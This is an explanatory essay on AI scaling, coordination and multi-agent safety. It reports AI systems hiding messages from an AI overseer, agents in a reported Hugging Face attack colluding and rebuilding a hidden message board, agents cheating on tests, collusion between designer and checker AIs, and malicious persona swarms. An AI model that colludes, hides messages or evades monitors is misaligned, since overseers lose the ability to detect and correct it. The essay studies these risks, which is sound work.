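With λ = 1, 100 agents do 100 times as much as one. With λ = 0.7 they do about 25 times as much, and with λ = 0.5 only 10 times. Ord puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of instances of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is similar to the estimates for human teams.

The formula shows why sceptics say that adding copies trades computing for speed. If λ is 0.5, a job that would take one agent 100 days takes a hundred agents 10 days, but they use 1,000 agent-days of computing, ten times as much as the single agent. Each further doubling of the group multiplies its speed by only about 1.4.

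Communication accounts for part of this overhead. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates how many separate answers a user could generate with the tokens that a debate consumes. If the question and each reply are equally long, and every agent reads all the others' first replies before giving a second, a two-round debate among five agents uses as many tokens as 20 separate answers. For a hundred agents, the equivalent is 5,150 answers, because the number of messages to read grows roughly with the square of the group's size. An orchestrator that passes on only short summaries avoids most of this token use, but the agents don't see whatever the summaries leave out.

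N^λ is a rule of thumb that can overestimate the gain from large groups. It rises without limit, whereas steps that must be done in sequence cap the gain from extra agents. If those steps make up a tenth of the job, the cap is tenfold, and with λ = 0.7 the formula already reaches that with 27 agents. It also can't describe a group like the one in the flag game, where extra members did harm. But λ isn't fixed, and training agents to work together may raise it.

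Noam Brown, who compared today's AIs to cavemen waiting for a civilisation, gives the sceptics some support. According to Understanding AI, he attributes less than a tenth of the credit for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result to the group of agents, and most of it to the strength of the underlying model. He also has no evidence that the effort needed 10,000 agents. It might have gone nearly as well with 1,000, but OpenAI had not run that expensive comparison.

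### When one success is enough

Optimists reply that much of the mathematics above concerns votes and averages, while discovery is usually a search. A mathematician looking for a proof doesn't need most attempts to succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is

1 − (1−p)^N

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, a hundred attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and 500 give more than 99 per cent. A majority vote over the same attempts would almost certainly fail.

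Benefiting from many attempts requires a way to recognise the successful one. A proof checker or a test suite can do that for some problems, but no quick test exists for a theory of ageing. Without a test, the right answer goes unnoticed among hundreds of wrong ones. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that the chance of at least one correct answer rose by 5 to 20 percentage points as groups grew to 30 agents, but voting captured almost none of that gain.

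Correlation limits searches too. A model with an average success rate of 1 per cent may have a 1 per cent chance on every problem, in which case 500 attempts at each will solve nearly all of them. Or it may always solve one problem in a hundred and never solve the rest, in which case 500 attempts solve no more than one attempt would. Fortuna and Bertalanič express this as a ceiling. Even with a perfect checker, extra attempts can solve only the problems on which a single instance has some chance of success.

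Sceptics can add that one instance could make the same 500 attempts one after another, so the group has again saved only time. The single instance might do better, because it could learn from its failures. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calls separate attempts "more samples" and uses "more agents" only for systems in which one agent reads another's output. The search formula is therefore a good reason to run many instances, but it doesn't show that they should talk to each other.

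### When speed becomes ability

The distinction between speed and ability is less firm when a user has a deadline, because a group that finishes in time can do something a single agent can't. A forecast of tomorrow's flood, for example, is useless if it arrives next week. Similarly, if a problem takes 500 attempts of a month each, one instance would need more than 40 years to make them all.

Speed can also produce ability when the results of one round of work improve the next. *Understanding AI* gives AI research as the main example. Agents that run experiments on how to train better models don't become cleverer, but the model that developers train with the results may be cleverer than they are. This holds even with diminishing returns, since at λ = 0.5 a hundred agents could do ten years of one agent's research labour in one year, and their successors would start the next year from a higher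 level.

People disagree about how far this could go. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect something like a century of technological progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, even if AI systems do not improve themselves. Brown does not expect AI research to become a hundred times faster any time soon, though he has not ruled out a threefold speedup. In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord argued that AI systems improving AI will probably not set off an intelligence explosion, a rapid and self-reinforcing rise in AI ability.

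The gain in speed is limited by the work that agents cannot accelerate. If half of a research project's time is spent waiting for experiments, agents that complete the other half ten times faster make the whole project only about 1.8 times faster. Even infinitely fast agents would only double its speed. Running more experiments in parallel would help, but in AI research those experiments compete with the agents for the same computing power.

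## The case that coordination is the danger

People who fear coordinated AI can accept most of what the sceptics say about copies. Pooling the judgments of a thousand instances adds little if they all make the same mistakes. But their similarity makes them more dangerous if they all act on the same bad aim. Speed alone can also do damage, when an attack succeeds before the defenders respond. On this view, the important questions are whose interests the coordination serves and whether anyone could stop it.

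### Three ways for a group to fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report by more than 40 researchers, gives the most detailed account of these dangers. It classifies failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but choose incompatible ways of reaching it. Hammond and colleagues trained one version of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on the American rule that drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on the Indian rule that they pull over to the left. Before this training, the models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulated scenes. Afterwards, the pair failed in 31 of 40, although each had learned a good rule.

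Conflict occurs when agents with different goals reach one outcome although another would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. One example comes from GovSim, a 2024 test in which agents fished a shared lake, grazed common pasture or managed industrial pollution. Of the 15 language models tested, even the most advanced kept the resource from collapsing only 54 per cent of the time.

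In the report, collusion covers any cooperation that people don't want, even if it benefits the agents' owners. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017, and adoption raised profit margins by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the algorithms learned to collude, although it rests on the rise in margins, not on any observed agreement between the programs. Safety researchers worry more about agents that deceive the people they work for, because many safety methods rely on one AI to check another. In an experiment in the report, researchers told GPT-4 to hide a message from an equally capable AI overseer, and it succeeded 26 per cent of the time. This shows that GPT-4 can hide messages, but not that it would do so without being told to.

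Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as agents get better at communicating and at predicting each other. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because more capable agents can pursue selfish or forbidden aims more effectively. The report lists seven risk factors that can lead to these failures.

| Risk factor | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents bluff, lie or fail to reach a bargain because each knows things the others don't |
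| Network effects | An error spreads from agent to agent, or agents built on one model fail together |
| Selection pressures | Training and competition favour agents that behave badly |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to one another in a loop; in 2011 two pricing programs on Amazon drove a biology textbook to $24 million |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, or they bind themselves to threats |
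| Emergent agency | A group acquires abilities or goals that none of its members has |
| Multi-agent security | Attackers gain new methods, such as dividing a harmful job among agents that each see a harmless part |

The list describes what could happen but gives no probabilities. In February 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which announced the taxonomy, acknowledged that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged. Hammond and colleagues also set aside nearly all the benefits of multi-agent systems, so their work is not a verdict on whether to build such systems.

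### Why AI systems might side with one another

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) makes a more extreme argument in *AGI Ruin*. If 20 superintelligences with different goals shared a world with humanity, he thinks the natural outcome would be for them to cooperate with each other but not with people.

Each of the 20 would gain more from dividing the world than from fighting over it, but they could rely on a bargain only if each could tell that the others would keep it. Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to check this by reasoning about one another's code. People could not reason reliably about such code, so they could not check a superintelligence's promise or take part in the bargain on equal terms.

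If he is right, using AIs to police each other would eventually stop working. In his example, people ask one AI to check another's design for molecular machines. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker secretly wants paperclips. The designer commits to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its designs. If the checker can verify that commitment, it does better by approving the design than by exposing it, even if the two have never exchanged a message.

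Yudkowsky specifies that human-level intelligences could not do this, so the argument is not evidence that present agents will collude. It also depends on the systems seeing enough of each other's workings to verify a promise. Competing companies have strong reasons to keep their code secret, and each can inspect its own system more easily than rival systems can. A coalition of AIs would not necessarily exclude people who still controlled something it needed, such as power stations. The engineer Eric Drexler disputes that collusion between highly capable systems is inevitable.

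### Two copies in a prisoner's dilemma

Copies of one model might predict each other more easily, because each can consider what it would do itself. The standard test case is the prisoner's dilemma. Hofstadter (1983) traces it to Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood of the RAND Corporation in 1950, in *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*. In the usual story, the police question two accomplices separately and offer each a reward for betraying the other. They cooperate with each other by staying silent and defect by talking. The story suits AI oversight because the police correspond to the overseers, who want the prisoners to defect.

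Suppose two instances, A and B, have both noticed a fault in a program they wrote together. Without communicating, each must decide whether to stay silent or report the other. The table lists A's payoff first.

| | B stays silent | B reports |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A reports | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B stays silent, A gets 5 by reporting and 3 by staying silent. If B reports, A gets 1 by reporting and 0 by staying silent. Reporting is better for A either way, and the same holds for B, so both report, as the overseer wants, and each gets 1.

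In *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery*, Hofstadter (1983) took a different view of players who recognise that they are in the same position. If A and B reason in exactly the same way, they will make the same choice, so one can't get 5 while the other gets 0. They can only get 3 each or 1 each, so both should stay silent. Hofstadter called this superrationality but left no full theory of it, as Demski and others explain in an entry for the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website.

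The players don't have to be identical for the argument to work. Let q be the probability that the other instance chooses as A does, whichever option A picks. A's expected payoffs are then

staying silent: 3q + 0(1−q) = 3q

reporting: 1q + 5(1−q) = 5 − 4q

Staying silent is better when 3q is greater than 5 − 4q, which is when q is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. If q is 90 per cent, silence is worth 2.7 and reporting 1.4. If q is 60 per cent, silence is worth 1.8 and reporting 2.6.

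This calculation treats A's choice as evidence about B's, which philosophers call evidential decision theory. Critics answer that A's choice doesn't cause B's, so if B has already decided, A still gains 1 or 2 points by reporting. This objection is weakest for two exact copies with identical inputs and no randomness, because neither could have chosen differently unless the other had too.

Real instances seldom meet those conditions, because their contexts differ and they usually draw their words at random. Their roles often differ too, and Hofstadter's argument is about symmetric games. A programmer deciding whether to hide a fault faces a different choice from a reviewer deciding whether to look for it. An overseer could also change the rewards. If reporting a silent partner earned 20 points rather than 5, silence would be the better choice only when q exceeded about 91 per cent. Perfect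 copies would still stay silent, but most pairs of instances would not be perfect copies.

Even perfect copies need not cooperate, because their training determines which choice they both make. If a model has learned to report no matter what its partner does, two copies of it will both report every time. The blogger Sean Goedecke discusses a case in which a model found that cooperating would help its own task. He infers that current models don't cooperate by default and don't treat other instances' tasks as their own.

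The dilemma also assumes that each instance cares about its own score. Two copies that want the same outcome in the world face no dilemma, because either one's success serves both. Hammond and colleagues point out that giving several AI systems exactly the same goal is much easier than finding two people who share one. Copies that shared a bad goal would not need superrationality to cooperate. Hammond and colleagues also list superrational reasoning among the possible remedies for conflict. An agent that holds back from attacking agents like itself is safer, unless it was meant to report them and holds back from that too.

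### Failing together without a plan

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson argues that a large group of AI instances could become dangerous even if none of them is a schemer. A schemer, which features in many accounts of AI takeover, is an AI that holds a hidden goal across all its tasks and waits for a good moment to act. An instance may instead behave well on most tasks but become misaligned in certain circumstances, for example by pursuing a high score by any means when it can't solve a problem honestly. Other instances of the same model are likely to do the same in similar circumstances.

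Suppose that 1,000 agents each have a 0.1 per cent chance of failing on a given day. On average, one fails each day. If they fail independently, the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is roughly one in ten million. If they always fail together, none fail on 999 days out of 1,000, and on the remaining day all 1,000 do. The correlation that made copies poor voters therefore also makes their failures harder to contain. The average is the same in both cases, so a developer who knows only the average can't tell which kind of group it has.

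Anderson describes two ways the misbehaviour could reach many agents. One agent can read another's suggestion or excuse and adopt it. Or the misbehaviour can come from text that many agents read, such as a company's main codebase or a popular website. If something in that text triggers misalignment, all of them are at risk, even if they never communicate. Anderson therefore wants developers to monitor agents with a different model, ideally from a different family, because a trigger that affects the agents could also affect a monitor built on the same model. He also warns that developers can't prove a system safe just by showing that it has no consistent hidden goal.

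Anderson is more cautious about how strongly misalignment spreads. Agents in the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue, but they had probably found the channel connecting them only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. Contact may have encouraged bad behaviour that had already begun. Anderson also cites Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), who found that the spread of misaligned ideas is currently easy to limit. But he suspects that realistic versions of this spread are hard to simulate, and he points to research on subliminal associations, which would be much harder to filter out of messages.

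He considers correlated failures less dangerous than a conspiracy of schemers. A thousand agents that all cheat on their own tests do a lot of damage, but they aren't necessarily working towards anything larger. The developer can also protect every instance at once after finding what triggers a shared weakness, though tests of agents in isolation may never reproduce the trigger.

### Whether groups grow more ambitious

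Anderson's second argument tries to explain how a larger aim could emerge. He expects groups of misaligned agents to have more ambitious goals, on average, than the agents that form them. He says the core of the argument loosely follows a post by Hu and Mallen on the indirect risk of takeover from swarms of agents. The argument has three parts, which he calls formation, drift and selection.

Formation concerns which agents look for allies. An agent that wants only to pass a test may manage alone, but one that wants control of a data centre will probably need more computing power, more permissions and help. Suppose 1 per cent of misaligned agents have ambitious goals, and half of those seek allies, while 2 per cent of the others do. Ambitious agents would then make up about 20 per cent of those seeking allies, twenty times their share of all misaligned agents.

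Drift happens after a group has formed. Members may occasionally pick up new goals, and an agent with a more ambitious goal has more reason to win others over to it. Over time, ambitious goals could spread through the group. Anderson calls this part of the argument more speculative. Nobody knows whether agents would adopt ambitious goals more readily than modest ones if both were promoted equally hard.

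Selection happens when a developer's monitoring or a routine clean-up destroys some groups but not others. The surviving groups will tend to be the most persistent and the best hidden. Anderson infers that they will also tend to be more ambitious. He adds that reports of such groups may enter the training data of later models and make new groups more likely, though he doesn't expect a large effect.

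Formation is the most convincing of the three because it requires only that agents with large aims need more help. But an agent can also get stuck on a modest task if the task is impossible, and Anderson's claim is mainly about a future in which capable agents rarely need help with small tasks. Selection doesn't show that a group that persists is ambitious. A group may keep reappearing because thousands of agents face the same difficult test, and a very ambitious group may be easier to notice because it needs more resources. The Hugging Face attack only partly supports the argument. The agents seem to have sought each other out mainly after getting stuck, and they rebuilt their message board after OpenAI unknowingly deleted it, but their goal stayed limited to their cybersecurity tests.

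Avoiding coordination altogether would not solve the problem, because each of the three failures in the Hammond taxonomy calls for different training. Agents that learn to follow an orchestrator may also defer to a group that has gone wrong, and OpenAI thinks such training contributed to the July attack. Agents that learn to resist outside pressure may start fights with other agents or refuse correction from their developers. Anderson doubts that having another AI grade the agents' conduct would be enough. If bad conduct still earned a high reward, the agents would be under pressure to hide it better or collude with the grader.

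### Manufactured majorities

People can also give agents a harmful goal. Anderson mentions a hacking group that divided a spying campaign among Claude agents so that each part looked harmless. Anthropic disclosed the campaign in November 2025. The same ability to coordinate many agents could help people manipulate the public for political ends.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared objectives in varied words, adapt to responses as they arrive, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. Older networks of false accounts posted much the same text on a fixed schedule, and platforms could catch them because their activity was too similar to be a coincidence.

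In the scenario, an operator first maps the communities on a network and gives each agent a suitable persona. The agents join in, pick up local slang and post at irregular hours. When the operator wants to promote a claim, the agents word it differently in each community and like one another's posts. They test many versions, keep those that attract the most attention and repeat the process. Because they never tire, they can stay for years and gradually change a community's opinions.

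Schroeder and colleagues call the result synthetic consensus. People often judge a claim by how many others seem to accept it, which is reasonable if the others have judged it independently. Suppose a reader is undecided and thinks each commenter is right 60 per cent of the time. If five independent commenters support the claim, the reader should put its probability at about 88 per cent. If all five are one operator's personas, they count as one opinion, and the reader should go no higher than 60 per cent. The reader should stay at 50 per cent if the operator would have promoted the claim whether or not it was true.

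The same agents could harass a journalist or candidate with abuse that looks spontaneous, or spread doubt about the officials who count votes. They could also fill the web with false stories that end up in the training data of later AI models. Schroeder and colleagues think this last tactic is already in use. They cite the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of websites. These sites have so few human visitors that the articles appear to be meant for the programs that collect training data.

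The size of the threat is much less certain than the mechanism. Schroeder and colleagues say the harms depend on how platforms rank, moderate and profit from posts. They report that Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and that 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content. They attribute part of this to the cost and slow pace of human-run operations, which AI could overcome. But cheaper and better posts still have to reach people who would not otherwise have seen them. Language models have changed firmly held beliefs in laboratory studies, but those participants had agreed to take part, while a stranger's post has to compete with everything else on a feed.

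Some trends may limit the damage. People are moving to smaller communities and relying more on verified sources, and platforms lose money if users give up on them. But Schroeder and colleagues note that the 2016 campaign also aimed to spread distrust, and that some operators may welcome exposure because it makes people suspect genuine accounts too. A study that measured only votes and opinions would miss this distrust, so researchers would also have to ask people whether they still believe the strangers they meet online are real.

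## The case for many AI systems under common rules

People who hold the fourth view accept that AI systems may collude but still expect many systems to be safer than one. If a single supreme system went wrong, nobody could correct it. Isolating every agent would prevent agents from doing most of what a group can do, and they may get around the isolation. They therefore want many different systems that check one another, under rules that people can enforce.

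### When collusion breaks down

The engineer Eric Drexler disputes that highly capable AI systems must collude, and he lists conditions under which they would not. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as a collection of services that each do a limited job, such as translating a text or designing a machine part. Some might be superhuman at their jobs and still untrustworthy, but he thinks people could safely use them to check each other's answers if they were arranged in the right way.

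A conspiracy is harder to sustain if it needs every member to cooperate. Suppose that 20 AI critics review a plan with a hidden flaw, and that each independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping quiet about it. If one objection can stop the plan, the plan passes about 12 per cent of the time. If a majority vote decides, it passes almost every time. Drexler therefore wants many reviewers and a procedure that lets a single objector stop a plan. But if each critic also wrongly objected to 5 per cent of good plans, independently of the others, the 20 critics would delay about 64 per cent of those plans, and somebody would have to sort the real objections from the false ones.

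The calculation fails if the critics are copies, because then all 20 may keep quiet together. Drexler asks for systems that differ in their history, knowledge and objectives. Some objectives should conflict, so that a critic succeeds by exposing the flaw a designer would prefer to hide.

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a later restatement in his newsletter AI Prospects, Drexler adds limited communication, since systems that can't exchange messages freely will struggle to agree on a false story. He also wants them to make one-off decisions with no memory of earlier ones. A system that never interacts with the others again can't punish them for reporting it or reward them for staying silent. And if it doesn't know which other systems are checking an answer, it risks being caught whenever it lies.

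Giving AI systems bounded tasks reduces their motive to collude. Drexler argues that providing a service, monitoring its quality and upgrading it are limited in scope and duration, so none of them requires a system with goals for the whole world. But a system with a narrow goal can still use methods that go far beyond its task, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* also describes how people could run a large project with such systems. Competing models propose plans and criticise each other's. People choose a plan, with advice from AI systems that compete to find problems. Specialised agents carry out the steps within a budget and a schedule, while other systems monitor them and report to people.

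Yudkowsky claims that superintelligences would bargain with each other and exclude humanity. This is a serious challenge to the scheme, because systems with different goals can still bargain. Drexler answers that systems clever enough to infer that others like themselves exist would also infer that others unlike themselves exist, including adversarial judges and competitors. They would then see that a joint deception was likely to fail. He also agrees with the AI researcher Paul Christiano that nobody had set out the argument for robust collusion with explicit assumptions.

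This is a good answer to the claim that collusion is inevitable, because a single workable arrangement would refute that claim. It doesn't show that developers will build that arrangement. Using several unrelated models costs more than copying one, and a critic with the right incentives may still be unable to spot a flaw. Drexler's argument concerns systems that answer questions, and it assumes that people control what information those systems receive. Agents that browse the web and read each other's files don't fit that description.

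### Civilisation as a superintelligence

Allison Duettmann, Mark S. Miller and Christine Peterson make a broader case for plurality in a book that Duettmann (2024) updated as *Gaming the Future*. Its chapter on AI, Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, argues that civilisation is already a superintelligence, combining the intelligence of people and institutions to solve problems that none of them could solve alone. They consider it aligned with human interests because it increasingly favours voluntary cooperation, in which each party expects to gain by its own standards. For example, a baker and a customer can exchange bread for money without agreeing about the meaning of life.

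The three authors would therefore bring AI systems into this framework instead of trying to decide which values an all-powerful AI should have. Their model is the US Constitution, which gives officials only the power their jobs require and sets institutions against each other. This slows government, but the framers cared more about avoiding tyranny than about efficiency. An essay in Fortune (2024) similarly attributes human progress more to norms and institutions that let people depend on one another than to rising IQ.

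Aiming for one supreme AI system could be dangerous long before anyone built it. A government that believes a rival will soon control an AI capable of taking over the world has a reason to attack first, even if such an AI is impossible.

AI systems that surpass people at everything might still trade with them. Suppose that in an hour an AI can produce 100 designs or 10 repairs, and a person can produce one design or one repair. The AI gives up ten designs for each repair it makes, while the person gives up only one, so both gain if the AI trades five designs for each of the person's repairs. Economists call this comparative advantage. It doesn't guarantee that the person earns enough to live on, however, and only enforceable rights would stop the AI from taking the person's land and electricity to run more machines if it could gain more that way.

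The authors accept that voluntary cooperation could break down if one entity grew nearly as large as the rest of the world combined. They also blame people's atrocities against animals on the lack of voluntary arrangements between species. This weakens their case, because animals have lived alongside civilisation for thousands of years without being able to refuse its terms, and so did enslaved people for much of that time. Civilisation has been far better for those who could refuse, so its record is reassuring only if people keep that ability once AI systems do most of the work.

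Like Yudkowsky, the authors worry that AI systems able to inspect each other's code could cooperate better with each other than with people. Such systems may also be able to communicate in the open without people noticing. The chapter describes a study by De Witt and colleagues in which an AI had negative inside information about Microsoft that it was not supposed to disclose. When someone asked it about investing in the company, it replied by mentioning clouds on the horizon. People found this cryptic, but a second AI worked out the information.

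### Designing the market between agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that many AI systems may come to coexist whether or not anyone chooses it. They suggest that AGI could first appear as a patchwork, a network of agents that each fall short of general intelligence but together have it. In their example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. One plans the report, another finds news and company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth analyses the trends.

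Businesses often choose a cheaper model that is good enough, which encourages this division of labour. The network might become generally intelligent gradually, or suddenly when somebody introduces a better way of assigning tasks. People might not notice, since tests of single agents would not reveal it. The hypothesis is less plausible if one general model becomes cheap enough to use for everything, because the network would then consist mostly of copies. But Tomašev and colleagues intend their safeguards for networks of fully general systems too.

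Their proposal has four layers.

| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Make harmful behaviour difficult or unprofitable | Gated links to the outside world, charges for harm to others, automatic halts |
| Baseline agent safety | Admit only agents that meet minimum standards | Resistance to manipulation, reliable shutdown, a separate sandbox for each agent |
| Monitoring and oversight | Catch failures that nobody foresaw | Independent human overseers, adversarial testing, a watch for clusters whose abilities jump |
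| Regulation | Hold people responsible from outside the market | Liability, insurance, limits on concentrated power, international standards |

The market would run in a sandbox, a controlled environment that separates agents from the open internet, banks and infrastructure. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) treats the permeability of this boundary as the designer's critical choice. With a completely open boundary, agents simply take part in the human economy, while a completely closed one allows them to do little harm but also little useful work.

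Inside the sandbox, prices would discourage harm. Near-duplicate entries make a shared database slower and less accurate for everyone, so an agent would pay a high fee to add text that is 95 per cent redundant and a low fee to add something new that others can verify. Circuit breakers, like those that halt trading on stock exchanges, would slow or stop agents when their activity looked dangerous. Overseers would keep some of the triggers secret, because agents could learn to stay just below a known limit. Safety checks might make careful agents slower and more expensive than careless ones, so Tomašev and colleagues propose certificates that would let safe agents charge more. They admit that the risks of a complex task are hard to estimate in advance.

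Four layers are much better than one only if they fail for different reasons. If each layer independently misses one harmful act in ten, one in 10,000 gets past all four, but if they all miss the same acts, one in ten still gets through. The layers could share a weakness if the agents and the AI judges that check their work run on the same model. Central controls are another shared weakness, because a company, a government or the patchwork AGI itself could capture them and turn them against everyone else. Much of the framework is still a plan, and Tomašev and colleagues say many of its measures need further development.

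### Making and enforcing rules together

People have also governed shared resources without handing control to a central authority. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed pastures, forests and irrigation systems for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified eight principles behind the arrangements that lasted.

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
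2. The rules suit local conditions, and what users contribute is in proportion to what they receive.
3. Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Those who monitor the resource answer to its users or are users themselves.
5. Penalties are graduated, rising with the seriousness and number of offences.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Outside authorities respect the users' right to organise.
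8. Large systems consist of smaller ones that govern themselves within a wider framework.

Graduated sanctions leave room for mistakes and emergencies. A farmer who takes water out of turn once in a drought may pay only a token fine, which shows the neighbours that someone is watching but doesn't drive the farmer out. An agent that keeps overloading a shared service might similarly have to slow down at first, then lose access for a day, then lose it permanently. The circuit breakers that Tomašev and colleagues propose also escalate, but they would rapidly block any agent that breaches trust. Rapid blocking makes more sense for software than for farmers, because an agent can repeat an offence thousands of times before anyone reviews the first.

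Collective choice is harder to extend to agents. People who help write a rule understand its purpose and can point out where it won't work, and they may be more willing to follow it. But if every agent had a vote, an owner could win by starting more copies, so the vote would have to belong to people, including those who own no agents but are affected by them. Tomašev and colleagues would exclude agents further by hiding the details of monitoring from them.

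Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, explains why written rules are not enough. *Alignment is social* (Hadfield, 2025) criticises the practice of extracting people's values and building them into an AI, because societies keep changing their norms. Hadfield developed the underlying theory with the political scientist Barry Weingast, and it appears in a paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute. The theory starts with punishment by third parties, such as criticism, exclusion or a refusal to do business. If people reliably punish the same behaviour, even selfish people will avoid it.

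They therefore have to agree on what counts as wrong. Suppose a merchant gains 10 by selling bad grain and loses 1 for each trader who then refuses to deal with him. If all 20 other traders regard the sale as cheating, he loses 20. If only eight do, he loses 8 and still comes out ahead. A classification institution, such as a court or a council of elders, decides for everyone whether the sale was cheating. Hadfield gives ancient Athens as an example in Hear This Idea's *Gillian Hadfield on Regulatory Markets, Silly Rules, and why Humans Invented Law*. Citizens sat on curved benches where they could see that everyone else had heard the court's decision, and then enforced it themselves.

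On this account, AI agents need normative competence, the ability to notice a penalty, work out which behaviour caused it and adjust. They also need reasons to help enforce the rules, and institutions that can tell them what is allowed as fast as they act. But the theory would fit a harmful group equally well, since agents that shunned any agent for reporting to its owner would also have stable norms. People therefore have to control the institution that decides what is wrong, and agents have to put its decisions above those of their peers.

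### Agents that can be copied or deleted

*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) raises the question of how well models of human behaviour predict what artificial agents will do. The institutions above mostly assume that their members have a lasting identity and something to lose. Ostrom's farmers, for example, had names and fields and would need water again the next year.

Suppose an agent earns 1 from each honest deal, or can gain 10 once by cheating, after which nobody will deal with it. If δ is the probability that each honest deal leads to another, honesty is worth

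1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1−δ)

This is greater than 10 only if δ is above 0.9. If an owner will delete an instance at the end of its current task, δ is 0 and exclusion is no threat. Exclusion is also no threat if the agent can return under a new name.

Tomašev and colleagues would give each agent a permanent cryptographic identifier tied to the verified legal identity of its owner, even if another agent created it. Before a high-stakes task, the agent would deposit a bond, which it would lose if it behaved maliciously or negligently. If overseers catch half of all cheats, the bond must exceed 20 to make cheating for a gain of 10 unprofitable. Because the money will usually be the owner's, the bond gives the owner a reason to choose and supervise agents carefully, but how the agent responds to it depends on the agent's training.

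Reputation is even harder to assign. If every copy inherits the original's record, one agent's good behaviour earns trust for a thousand new ones, but if none does, each instance of a reliable model has to build a record from scratch. A model update may also change how an agent behaves under the same identifier. Since copies tend to fail in similar circumstances, a register should probably record the model version and owner as well as the instance. Banning a whole model, however, would penalise users who had done nothing wrong.

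Accountability matters even when an agent does what its user wants. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that aligning an agent with its user doesn't assure others that someone will be held responsible if the user orders it to break the law. AI Frontiers favours registration so that investigators can trace harm to those responsible, but says the infrastructure to identify and track today's agents doesn't exist yet. Registration would help least with an agent that had escaped and was running copies of itself on stolen computers. It would have no bond to forfeit and no responsible owner, and other agents could refuse to deal with it only if they recognised it.

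## Do many instances beat one given equal computing?

A comparison of one agent with a group at equal compute can match the tokens they write while reasoning, the number of steps they may take, or the hours they run. Suppose ten agents reason for 1,000 tokens each and a single agent reasons for 10,000. The totals match, but all ten agents have to read the instructions, and the group may finish in a tenth of the time. Matching reasoning tokens without counting time therefore favours the single agent, while matching hours favours the group.

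### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest controlled test. Its researchers, at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, are a different team from the Kim and colleagues who studied societies of thought. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

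Each model worked alone and in four kinds of group. Independent agents never communicated, and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. A centralised group had an orchestrator that assigned and checked the work. In a decentralised group, the agents debated until they agreed. A hybrid group had an orchestrator, but its sub-agents could also talk to one another. Every arrangement had the same instructions, tools and reasoning budget, so a single agent got more rounds of reasoning than each member of a group.

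*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) covers 260 configurations from six task sets. Each configuration is one combination of model, arrangement and task set. Fortune (2025) reported on an early version of the paper, which had 180 configurations from four of those sets.

| Task set | Single agent | Best group | Relative change across the four kinds of group |
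|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | −35% to +9% |
| Office work with 16 tools | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software faults | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | −70% to −39% |

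Averaged over everything, groups did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents, but this average hides very large differences between tasks.

The finance tasks resemble the work of a junior analyst. A single agent searched the news about a merger, then moved on to company filings, and examined neither in depth. In the centralised group, one agent covered regulation and news, another read the filings, a third assessed the effects on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. None of the three had to wait for another's answer before starting.

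In the Minecraft tasks, an agent has to craft objects from the materials it holds. To build a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralised group assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. Looking up the recipe took a single step, and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent had useful work to do. The agents' messages also used up part of the budget for reasoning.

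The budgets may have been less equal than reported. Kim and colleagues say they matched total reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per trial. But they also report that single agents had about three times as many successes per token as centralised groups, although both succeeded about equally often overall. This implies that the groups used roughly three times as many tokens, perhaps because the matched budget left out some of their messages. A stricter comparison would probably make the groups' losses larger and the finance gain smaller, though a gain of 28 percentage points is unlikely to disappear entirely.

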